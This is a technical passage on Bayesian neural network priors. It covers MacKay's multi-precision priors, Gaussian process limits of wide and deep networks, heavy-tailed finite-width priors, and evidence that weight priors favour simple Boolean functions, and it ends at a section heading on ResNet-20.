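A made-up example shows why such a network scores badly. Suppose it has 20 well-determined weights of typical size 1 in one layer and 20 of typical size 0.1 in the other. A single precision fitted to both layers gives a prior variance of about 0.5, which is far too wide for the small weights. A separate precision for each layer raises the log prior density at the peak by about 32. The trained function, its fit and its test error are the same either way.

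MacKay then gave separate precisions to three classes of weights: those from the inputs to the hidden units, the hidden units' biases, and all the weights and biases of the output layer. The update rule for λ still applies, with a separate γ and sum of squares for each class. MacKay called the correlation between the score and the test error "extremely good" with this prior and "much poorer" with a single rate of decay. He judged this from scatter plots and gave no coefficient, so the size of the improvement is hard to know. Thodberg (1993), in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, applied the framework to real spectroscopy data and also found that the networks with the highest marginal likelihood generalised well.

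### Why a single precision is inconsistent

MacKay's case against the first prior did not rest on the scatter plot alone. He also had an argument about units of measurement. Write a network's output as

y = Σ_j v_j tanh(a_j·x + b_j) + d.

Recording the joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes every input 57.3 times larger, so the weights a_j must be 57.3 times smaller for the network to compute the same function. The biases b_j and the output layer do not change. If the outputs change from metres to centimetres, v_j and d must be 100 times larger, while a_j and b_j stay the same.

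The first section's example, f(x) = wx, had one weight, so changing its prior precision could always make up for a change of units. Here a single λ cannot do this, because the weights need different adjustments. If the prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 1 when the angles are in radians, then keeping the same function prior in degrees requires a standard deviation of 1/57.3 for the input weights and 1 for the rest. With one λ for all the weights, the function prior therefore depends on the choice of units, which is irrelevant to how the robot arm moves. With three precisions, a change of units changes only their values, and the update rules find the new ones.

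This rules out the single-precision prior but does not show that the three-precision prior is right. Under it, the weights are still independent Gaussians, and many other priors would pass the same test.

### Whether to revise the model when score and test error disagree

MacKay's general advice is to treat such a failure as an opportunity to learn, and to try new models until one makes the data more probable. Someone who looked only at test error would miss the failure, because the networks with mismatched layers had good test errors. In the same paper, MacKay mentions an earlier case from image reconstruction, where the Bayesian choice of λ gave poor results, which revealed that the prior was bad. The search for a better one produced the priors used in the best methods of the time.

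It also reports an experiment in which the search works on functions directly. The model is a Fourier series, like the one in the previous section, with a prior variance proportional to 1/d^p on the coefficients at frequency d. The matched prior in that section corresponds to p = 4. On 37 points from a jagged curve, the log marginal likelihood was −5.6 for p = 3 and −35.8 for p = 6, and test error on 90 further points ranked the values of p similarly. On a smoother data set, p = 4 and p = 5 were best and nearly tied, and the log marginal likelihood for p = 2 was about 14 lower.

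But a disagreement does not always mean that the prior is bad. MacKay lists other causes, none of which is a reason to change the model. Test error is noisy. When he chose λ using two different test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, the two values differed by more than the full width of the error bar that the marginal likelihood gave for λ. Test error also usually measures only the single best-fitting function, while the marginal likelihood covers the whole posterior peak. And two models with identical best fits can have different Occam factors, as the Gaussian priors of the previous section did.

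An inaccurate approximation can also produce a disagreement. To check for this, one can simulate data sets from each candidate model and compute every candidate's log marginal likelihood on them. On average over data sets drawn from a model, that model has a higher log marginal likelihood than any other fixed model, so if the scores systematically favour a model that did not generate the data, the calculation is wrong.

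Lotfi and colleagues object to the advice itself: a search for models with higher marginal likelihood can overfit just as a search for weights with higher likelihood can. They fitted a Gaussian process whose mean function was a small neural network, and trained that network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The result followed the training points closely and made poor, overconfident predictions outside their range. The reason is visible in the formula. For targets y, mean m and covariance matrix K (including the noise), the log marginal likelihood is

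−½ (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log det K + constant.

The second term is the complexity penalty, and m does not appear in it, so the network in the mean could bend by any amount without increasing the penalty. They say the conditional marginal likelihood would not prevent this either, since maximising it still means fitting the points it scores.

MacKay's theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only models fixed before the data arrive. He discusses the extreme case, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It predicts exactly the data that occurred, so its marginal likelihood is enormous. MacKay replies that it belongs to an immense family of similar hypotheses, one for every possible data set, and that each deserves a correspondingly tiny prior probability. This is correct, but in an open-ended search nobody keeps count of the models they might have tried,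 so the penalty is hard to apply.

The objection has much less force against what MacKay did to his networks, which was to replace one tuned precision with three. This can't lower the maximised score, because the three precisions can always be set equal, so some of the improvement is automatic. The right correction is an Occam factor for each precision. Suppose 20 well-determined weights fix a precision, and the prior allowed their standard deviation to lie anywhere within three orders of magnitude. Averaging over that precision, instead of taking its best value, then lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.9. In the example with layers of size 1 and 0.1, adding the second precision raises the maximised log marginal likelihood by 32, and its Occam factor lowers it by about 3. A neural network in the mean function has hundreds or thousands of tuned numbers, with no Occam factor for any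 of them. Putting a prior on its weights and averaging over them would restore the penalty by adding their uncertainty to K.

So the number of quantities that the search maximises over, rather than averages over, matters more than the size of the model. In an exchange with MacKay published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman said that he almost always wished he were fitting a bigger model, and that bigger models need bigger prior distributions. It also helps if the reason for a revision comes from outside the data, as the argument about units did. The last safeguard is a fresh test set, because once test error has prompted a change of prior, the same test points are no longer an independent check on whether the change worked.

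The argument about units also leaves open how the prior should change as the network grows. Radford Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports that large networks gave good results on small data sets, provided the prior was designed to approach a sensible limit as hidden units were added. Neal concluded that, with such a prior, a small data set is no reason to limit the size of the network.

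## Networks made wider and deeper: what Gaussian weights imply about functions

Neal (1994) wanted the distribution over functions to approach a limit as networks grow. That limit depends on the architecture as well as the weight prior, so the same independent Gaussian prior on weights can imply very different functions in a wide network and in a deep one.

### One hidden layer and the central limit theorem

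Take a network with H hidden units and one output,

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(a_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to H,

and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. Let σ_v² be the variance of each output weight v_j. The output weights average to zero, so f(x) does too. For the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, cross terms such as v₁v₂ also average to zero, which leaves H identical contributions:

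Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = H σ_v² C(x, x′), where C(x, x′) = E[φ(a·x + b) φ(a·x′ + b)].

E averages over the incoming weights and bias of a single hidden unit. If σ_v stays fixed, the variance of the function grows in proportion to the width. For a ReLU unit whose input has variance 1, C(x, x) is ½. With σ_v = 1, the output then has a standard deviation of 5 with 50 hidden units and a standard deviation of 50 with 5,000 hidden units.

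Neal fixes this by setting σ_v² = ω²/H, where ω² does not depend on H, so the covariance is ω²C(x, x′) at every width. The output is a sum of many small independent terms with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a Gaussian process with kernel ω²C. Step-function hidden units give functions as rough as Brownian motion, and tanh units give smooth ones.

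Neal proved that the limit exists but did not give a formula for the kernel. Two years later, Williams derived the kernels for sigmoidal and Gaussian-shaped units in *Computing with infinite networks*. With these kernels, predictions from an infinite network take time proportional to n³ for n training examples. If the noise is Gaussian, the Gaussian process formula from the previous section also gives the exact marginal likelihood, with no Laplace approximation and no symmetric copies to count.

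The scaling strongly affects comparisons between widths. Suppose a very wide network has 100 almost noise-free targets and a function prior already much too broad for them. Making it ten times wider with σ_v fixed multiplies the kernel by ten and lowers the log marginal likelihood by about ½ × 100 × log 10, or 115. The mean prediction barely changes, but the error bars between training points grow by a factor of 3.2. With Neal's scaling, the log marginal likelihood instead levels off at the Gaussian process's value, so adding width does not keep lowering it.

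### The kernel, layer by layer

Lee and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). Give each weight a variance of σ_w² divided by the number of units feeding into it, and each bias a variance of σ_b². The inputs to the first hidden layer have covariance K¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d for inputs with d components. Each further layer then applies the same rule:

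K^(l+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)].

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by K^l at the two inputs. The rule works because the layer below is a Gaussian process, so the average over its infinitely many units equals an expectation over two Gaussian variables.

Lee and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one at a time, though for Gaussian weights they also gave a derivation that does not depend on the order. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews and colleagues let the widths grow together. They also pointed out that Cho and Saul had earlier found the correct recursion through a faulty argument. Fortuin writes in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) that, under mild conditions, if the prior converges, the posterior does too.

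For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form, the arccosine kernel. Set σ_w² = 2 and leave out the biases. The variance of the output then stays the same from layer to layer, and for two inputs of equal length the correlation ρ changes at each hidden layer to

[√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π.

In a wide ReLU network, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. When the network is deep, the prior therefore favors functions that take nearly the same value at unrelated inputs, even though every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero.

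For two such inputs, with output variance 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the log marginal likelihood is 5.1 lower with ten hidden layers than with one if the targets are +1 and −1. If both targets are +1, it is 0.9 higher. Adding layers can therefore raise or lower the marginal likelihood, depending on whether the real function varies between unrelated inputs. We can't use the infinite-width limit to determine what a trained network of ordinary width would predict, because the limit leaves out part of how such a network learns from data.

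### What the limit loses

Fix the hidden weights of a finite one-layer network and only the output weights remain uncertain. The model is then Bayesian linear regression on H features, which is a Gaussian process with kernel

K̂(x, x′) = (ω²/H) Σ_j φ(a_j·x + b_j) φ(a_j·x′ + b_j).

Different draws of the hidden weights give different kernels, and each kernel has its own marginal likelihood on the data. The posterior over hidden weights favours draws whose kernels have high marginal likelihood, which is how the features adapt to the data. The network's marginal likelihood is the average of the kernels' marginal likelihoods over the prior. As H grows, K̂ approaches ω²C, with fluctuations that shrink like 1/√H. In the limit, on a fixed data set, every draw gives the same kernel, so the posterior no longer favours some draws over others.

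Neal saw it as a drawback of Gaussian output weights that no single hidden unit contributes a noticeable part of the function in the infinite-width limit. MacKay's robot arm problem illustrates a related drawback. Its two outputs share their hidden units, so in a finite network a feature that helps predict one coordinate can also be used to predict the other. The outputs are uncorrelated under the prior because they have separate output weights. In the limit they are also jointly Gaussian and therefore independent, so data on the first coordinate do not affect predictions of the second.

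Convolutional networks can also lose the effect of weight sharing as their number of channels goes to infinity. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which forces them to treat a pattern alike wherever it occurs. Weights at different places in the filter are independent, so the kernel at one position depends only on matching positions in the two images at the layer below. Sharing the filter adds correlations between different positions, but these never reach the output's kernel if the last layer has separate, independent weights for each position. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak et al., 2019) proves that without pooling the limit is the same with and without weight sharing. The two infinite networks therefore have the same marginal likelihood on every data set, even though weight sharing helps finite networks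 trained by gradient descent. Pooling averages over positions, which brings the correlations into the output's kernel.

How much these losses matter in practice depends on the comparison. Matthews and colleagues sampled the posteriors of finite Bayesian networks with an asymptotically exact method and found that the networks' predictions were sometimes very close to those of the matching Gaussian process. In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) attribute the limited use of infinite networks to their poorer performance.

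Some changes to the prior keep the features. Output weights with infinite variance lead to a non-Gaussian limit, an α-stable process, in which a few large weights dominate and individual units still matter. Fortuin also describes limits in which only some layers become infinitely wide, and these recover the ability to learn features. *Trace-Class Gaussian Priors for Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks with MCMC* (Sell and Singh, 2020) keeps Gaussian weights but makes their variances shrink from unit to unit along a layer, fast enough for the sum to converge. Each new unit then adds a smaller correction and leaves the priors of the existing weights unchanged, whereas under the 1/H rule it changes the prior of every other weight in the layer. Swapping two units now changes the prior density, unlike in the networks of the first section.

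### Ten weights in a row

Depth changes the function prior even in a network of width one. A chain of L linear units with one weight each computes f(x) = s·x, where s = w₁w₂…w_L and every weight has a standard normal prior. For every L, the model contains the same functions, the straight lines through the origin.

For L = 2, the density of s follows from averaging over the first weight:

p(s) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−(w² + s²/w²)/2) dw/|w| = K₀(|s|)/π,

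where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. It goes to infinity at s = 0 and falls off roughly like e^(−|s|), whereas a Gaussian is finite at zero and falls off like e^(−s²/2). Noci and colleagues give the density for any number of layers, in terms of a family of special functions called Meijer G-functions.

We can compute the moments of s without special functions because the weights are independent. The variance is 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1 at every depth, and the fourth moment is 3^L because a standard normal variable has fourth moment 3. The logarithm of |s| is a sum of L terms, each with mean −0.635, so the geometric mean of |s| is e^(−0.635L).

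| Number of weights L | Geometric mean of the slope's size | Probability that the slope is steeper than 1 | Fourth moment | Prior density at a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 32% | 3 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 21% | 9 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 8% | 243 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 2% | 59,049 | 0.0094 |

With ten weights, most draws give an almost flat line, and the variance stays at 1 only because a few draws are extremely steep. Changing the width of the weight prior rescales the slopes but doesn't change the shape of their distribution. A standard deviation of 1.89 per weight would bring the geometric mean back to 1, but the variance would then be about 330,000.

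If the data determine the slope precisely, the marginal likelihood is proportional to the prior density at the true slope. A true slope of 1 favours the model with one weight over the model with ten by a factor of about 26. A true slope of 0.0017, measured with the same relative precision, favours the model with ten weights by a factor of about 80. In both cases the two models make practically the same predictions after conditioning on the data.

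In *Avoiding Pathologies in Very Deep Networks*, Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014) studied deep Gaussian processes, where each layer is a random function that feeds its output to the next. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole composition at an input is the product of its layers' slopes, each of which is Gaussian. The slope of a deep composition is therefore close to zero at a typical input, as in the linear chain, but it now varies between inputs within the same function. The function is flat almost everywhere, with rare, very steep jumps. With several inputs and outputs per layer, the composition depends mostly on a single direction in its input. To avoid these problems, they connected the original input to every layer.

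### Exact priors for finite ReLU networks

Noci and colleagues derived the exact prior over a ReLU network's output at a single input, for any finite width and depth, with Gaussian weights and no biases. Given one layer's activations, the weighted sums computed by the next layer are Gaussian, with variance proportional to the sum of the squared activations. Because the activations are random, the output is a Gaussian variable with a random variance.

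With m units in each hidden layer and weight variance 2/m, every hidden layer multiplies that variance by a random factor. A ReLU unit with a standard normal input has an average squared output of ½ and an average fourth power of 3/2, so the factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. A network with L layers of weights has L − 1 such factors. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is therefore

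3 (1 + 5/m)^(L−1).

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. For a network with ten layers of weights, the formula gives a kurtosis of 3.1 at width 1,000, 4.7 at width 100 and 115 at width 10.

Noci and colleagues also let depth and width grow together. If depth grows more slowly than width, the output becomes Gaussian. If depth grows in proportion to width, the output's moments approach those of a Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable, because the logarithm of the variance is a sum of many small random terms. In simulations at width 100 with up to 50 layers, this mixture closely matched the distribution of 10,000 prior draws. The ratio of depth to width is therefore a better guide than width alone to whether the Gaussian limit applies.

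A narrow ReLU network can also output exactly zero, because nothing reaches the output if every unit in some hidden layer is inactive at an input. In a network with nine hidden layers of three units each, this happens in 70% of prior draws. In a wide network, standard normal weights instead make the output variance very large. For an input of length 1, the variance is (m/2)^(L−1), or about 2 × 10^15 for ten layers of width 100. Noci and colleagues recommend choosing the output variance first and then dividing it among the layers. This sets the scale of the output distribution, but its shape still depends on the ratio of depth to width.

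Extra width makes the bulk of the distribution look Gaussian but doesn't remove the heavy tails. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, bounded the probability that a unit in layer l exceeds t by a term of the form exp(−κt^(2/l)). The tails are Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second, and heavier in deeper layers. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same exponent, 2 divided by the depth, in a bound on the prior predictive density of a ReLU network.

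Coulson and Wells then asked whether such tails are heavy enough for good estimation. Their test problem is to estimate p unknown means from one observation of each, with noise of variance 1. The prior for the means is the distribution of a random network's p outputs at one fixed input. Using the observations themselves as the estimates gives an expected total squared error of p, and no method has a lower worst-case error. Coulson and Wells proved that for three or more means, the fixed-scale network prior gives an error above p for some true values. Its tails still fall faster than any power of the distance from zero, so it pulls large means too strongly towards zero. A suitable prior on the output variance fixes this when p is at least 5. This resembles MacKay's treatment of λ as unknown, but the result concerns a single input and gives no guarantee about learning a function.

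### Whether more data outweigh the prior

With enough data, a reasonable prior should stop mattering, and the predictions should contract around the truth. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, tested whether this holds for networks that grow with the data. They put a Gaussian prior on the output weights and a discrete prior on the hidden weights, with equal probability on 200,000 settings drawn from a Gaussian. For each setting, the posterior over the output weights can be computed exactly, so the posterior predictive is a mixture of 200,000 Gaussians, each weighted by the marginal likelihood of the data given its hidden weights.

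With 10 input dimensions, up to 98% of the settings received a weight above one in a million. With more dimensions and about as many training points as hidden units, a single setting often received nearly all the weight. At 100 dimensions and 100 hidden units there are 10,000 hidden weights, and 200,000 random settings cover very little of that space, so the concentration may reflect too few settings rather than good features identified by the data. Fisher and Marzouk expected larger data sets to need more settings.

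Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 weight settings with the same high marginal likelihood and the same training error. The settings differed by more than swapping or rescaling units, and they gave different predictions at new inputs. When the numbers of training points, hidden units and input dimensions grew in fixed proportion, the predictive variance didn't shrink, and at 0.7 training points per input dimension it increased. They concluded that the prior's influence never completely disappears in overparameterised networks, and that an approximation built around one posterior peak will be overconfident.

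Part of the failure to contract would also occur in linear regression. With 0.7 training points per input dimension, the data leave 30% of the directions in input space unexplored however many dimensions there are, and predictions along those directions stay at the prior. This doesn't explain why the variance increases, which Fisher and Marzouk suggest may be due to the growing excess of parameters over data. They also chose the prior probability of their constructed settings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much probability an ordinary Gaussian prior would give them.

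A prior can do much better when the input dimension stays fixed. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) uses one-hidden-layer networks and draws the number of hidden units at random before drawing the weights. The prior doesn't change with the amount of data, and designing it requires no knowledge of how smooth the true function is. Its conditions ensure that it places enough probability near the true function, which also keeps the marginal likelihood from becoming too small. The posterior then contracts at close to the best rate any method can guarantee. Because the width has its own prior, the posterior weighs each width by its marginal likelihood, so the network's size depends on the data rather than on a fixed ratio of width to sample size.

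## Networks on Boolean inputs: weight priors that favour simple functions

Deep networks with Gaussian weights tend to compute nearly constant functions, which lowered the marginal likelihood in the previous section whenever the real function varied. Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford argue that this tendency towards simple functions is the main reason neural networks generalise. Most of their evidence comes from networks whose inputs are short strings of bits, because the number of possible functions is then finite and one can estimate the probability of each.

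### The share of weight space that each function gets

A single unit with one input bit x that outputs 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. The sign of b decides the output at x = 0, and the sign of w + b decides it at x = 1. The lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 therefore cut the plane of weight settings into four wedges, one for each function. The wedges for the two constant functions span 135 degrees each, and those for copying and reversing span 45 degrees each. If w and b have independent standard normal priors, their joint density is the same in every direction, so each function's probability is its wedge's share of the full circle. The two constant functions get 3/8 each, and copying and reversing get 1/8 each.

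For any network whose output is rounded to 0 or 1, the prior probability P(f) of a function f is the total prior probability of the weight settings that compute it.

If the labels contain no errors, the marginal likelihood also becomes simple. A function that gives every training label correctly has likelihood 1, and any other function has likelihood 0, so

p(D) = Σ P(f), summed over the functions that fit the training labels.

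The marginal likelihood is the probability that randomly drawn weights classify the whole training set correctly. In the one-bit example, suppose the only training label is a 1 at x = 0. The functions "always 1" and "reverse" fit, so the marginal likelihood is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The posterior probability of "always 1" is 3/4, so the model predicts a 1 at x = 1 with probability 3/4. A uniform prior over the four functions would predict it with probability 1/2. If both labels turn out to be 1, the marginal likelihood is 3/8, compared with 1/4 under the uniform prior. If the second label is 0, the marginal likelihood is 1/8, and the uniform prior still gives 1/4. The probabilities of all possible label sets add up to 1, so a prior that gives some of them more probability than the uniform prior does must give others less.

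### Functions as strings of 128 bits

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these probabilities for a network with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits by listing its outputs in order. There are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such strings, and the network can compute almost all of them.

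They drew weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the formula has no constants to fit. Under this formula, the most common function has about 1.1% of the prior probability, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. Gaussian and uniform weight priors of several widths gave nearly the same curve. If the formula is right, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can measure only about the top ten orders. The functions common enough to appear in the sample would then account for only about a fifth of the total probability, and the rest of the curve is extrapolation.

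To see which functions were common, they needed a measure of complexity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, which splits a string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. The score is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by 7 (the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, 128). A constant string scores 7 by definition. The function that copies its last input bit gives 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and one long repeat, so it scores 21.

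All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The results were similar when complexity was measured by the size of the smallest Boolean formula for a function, or by either of two scores for how often flipping input bits changes the output.

A coding argument explains one direction of this result. Given a short description of the network and its weight prior, a function with probability P(f) can be specified in about −log₂ P(f) further bits. A function with probability 2^−20 therefore has a description of about 20 bits plus a constant, so a complex function can't have high probability. But a simple function can still have low probability, and the argument also holds for networks with no bias towards simple functions. The strength of that bias has to be measured or proved separately.

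*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives such a proof for a cruder kind of simplicity, where a simple function is one that gives nearly all inputs the same label. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, this bias grows with depth. The correlations in the previous section explain why, since two inputs at right angles get the same label in 60% of prior draws with one hidden layer and in 84% with ten.

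### From the prior to error bounds on images

Valle Pérez and colleagues also put the marginal likelihood into a PAC-Bayes bound for error-free classification. With m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of a function drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/p(D)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

They estimated p(D) from the Gaussian process limit for two-class versions of three image data sets, with 10,000 training images each. Solving the bound for p(D) shows roughly what marginal likelihood lies behind each figure. These are the results for a four-layer convolutional network:

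| Data set | Test error | Upper bound on error | Log marginal likelihood implied by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | −1,400 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | −1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | −6,600 |

If all labellings were equally likely, the log marginal likelihood would be −6,900 on every data set. The weight prior therefore suits the digit labels very well and the CIFAR-10 labels only slightly, at least for this network.

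The bounds depend on the variance of the weight prior. For a fully connected network with a weight variance of 1, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, even though the test error was lower for MNIST. The bounds rose above 50% when Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller variance they measured in trained networks. They suggest that training may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does.

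### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

A bias in the function prior explains the success of ordinary training only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. The main task was to tell even digits from odd after training on 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions fit the training data. They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopping each when it first classified every training image correctly. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

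The two samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws, and each function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Their explanation is that the volumes of weight space belonging to different functions differ by so many orders of magnitude that SGD should also reach a function with a large volume from many more starting points.

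The agreement is a little less striking than the number of possible functions, 10^30, suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. The experiment therefore shows mainly that both methods tend to misclassify the same images, at about the same rates. This is still good evidence that much of the test accuracy comes from the prior, because predictions from a prior with no useful bias would be wrong on half the test images.

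The match between SGD and the posterior was much worse when the task became less regular. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. The average error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for SGD. Training settings also mattered. With Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all, but more than doubling the error is a large difference for someone choosing between two good networks.

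### Making the bias weaker

None of these experiments varied the bias towards simplicity separately from the network, so some other property of networks might have produced the good predictions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the bias itself by varying the standard deviation σ_w of the weight prior from 1 to 8 in ten-layer tanh networks on the same 7-bit inputs. With small weights, such a network is in an *ordered* regime, where the signals from different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Above a threshold it becomes *chaotic*, and even similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. A 2023 version of the paper contains a proof that every function is equally likely in the fully chaotic limit. Any m training labels then have marginal likelihood 2^−m, and they do not change the predictions for other inputs. ReLU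 networks have no chaotic regime of this kind, so the width of the weight prior hardly affected the 2018 results.

They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This was not enough to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows like 2^K. If P(f) falls like 2^−K, the growth cancels, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. At σ_w = 1, the networks came close to this. If P(f) falls only like 2^−0.9K, the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times more probable than those of complexity 20, and most functions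 that fit the training data by chance are complex.

Mingard and colleagues then used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.001 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior probability of that level by this factor, averaged over the five most accurate functions they had at that level. The predictions closely matched the SGD results for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes.

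Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more errors as σ_w increased. Increasing σ_w changes both the prior and the starting point of training, so the two effects can't be separated using the image results alone. The Boolean prediction is better evidence of the prior's effect because it reproduces the difference using only the prior and the targets.

### Finite function spaces and continuous inputs

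A serious objection to the Boolean experiments is that most real inputs are continuous. Turning a function into a string of bits discards the distances between inputs, and for images or measurements it matters a great deal whether a small change in the input changes the output. One can divide a continuous space into cells and list the function's output on each, but the complexity of the resulting string depends on how one draws and orders the cells.

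One reply is that sampling needs a finite set of functions, and that a better complexity measure would probably give similar results, since several measures already did. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the measures were all applied to the same strings, and their agreement is little evidence that the strings preserve what matters in a continuous function.

The image experiments are a better reply, because their complexity measure, the critical sample ratio, uses distances. It is the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled point within a small box around them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from a convolutional network with random weights, and the more probable labellings had lower ratios. But a low ratio is close to plain smoothness, which many older methods also favour. Valle Pérez and colleagues answer that smoothness alone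 is too weak a preference when there are many input variables. Dividing each of 20 variables into two ranges gives about a million regions, and a prior that only requires a constant label within each region leaves roughly 2^1,000,000 labellings about equally likely.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a doubtful name for what networks favour. Copying a binary number is about as simple as a program can be, yet a fully connected network trained to copy only odd numbers tends to fail on even ones. The last digit was always 1 in training, and always outputting 1 there is also a simple rule. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so it can't implement the objective simplicity that Kolmogorov complexity might offer. By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that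 minimising the size of the weights is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. However, that result concerns the smallest weights that compute a function, while P(f) depends on the volume of all the weights that compute it.

### Targets that are not simple

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing on random targets, as it must on average over all targets. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes how researchers used the strong simplicity bias of Transformers to construct noisy Boolean data sets that Transformers fail to learn.

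The usual defence is that real data are structured, and the success of networks on so many problems supports it. The marginal likelihood is a partial check for a particular data set, since it falls by many orders of magnitude as the labels become more random. But a low value could mean either that the labels are irregular or that the prior favours the wrong kind of regularity. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the poor CIFAR-10 bound above, because people can sort those photographs easily.

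### Wide networks standing in for finite ones

Almost all of the Bayesian probabilities for image tasks came from the infinite-width Gaussian process. To check this approximation, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared its probabilities for labellings of 10 MNIST images with the frequencies in 10 million random draws of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. The two agreed very well, but 10 images have only 1,024 possible labellings. The marginal likelihood also needs a further approximation because the outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. Two common approximations gave log marginal likelihoods for 1,000 inputs that differed by up to about 10%. A discrepancy of that size changes an error bound only modestly, but it could reverse a comparison between two architectures.

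Sampling real networks gives more mixed results. The most direct method, Guess and Check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that these networks generalise worse than networks trained with SGD. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, Guess and Check generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimated the weight-space volume around trained networks and found it smaller for those that overfit, as the Oxford group's account predicts.

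Training set size may explain some of the disagreement. In tests on three architectures and two data sets, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Mingard and colleagues (2020) similarly found that SGD matched the posterior much more closely with 20,000 MNIST images than with 1,000.

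## ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10: a standard weight prior and the cold posterior effect

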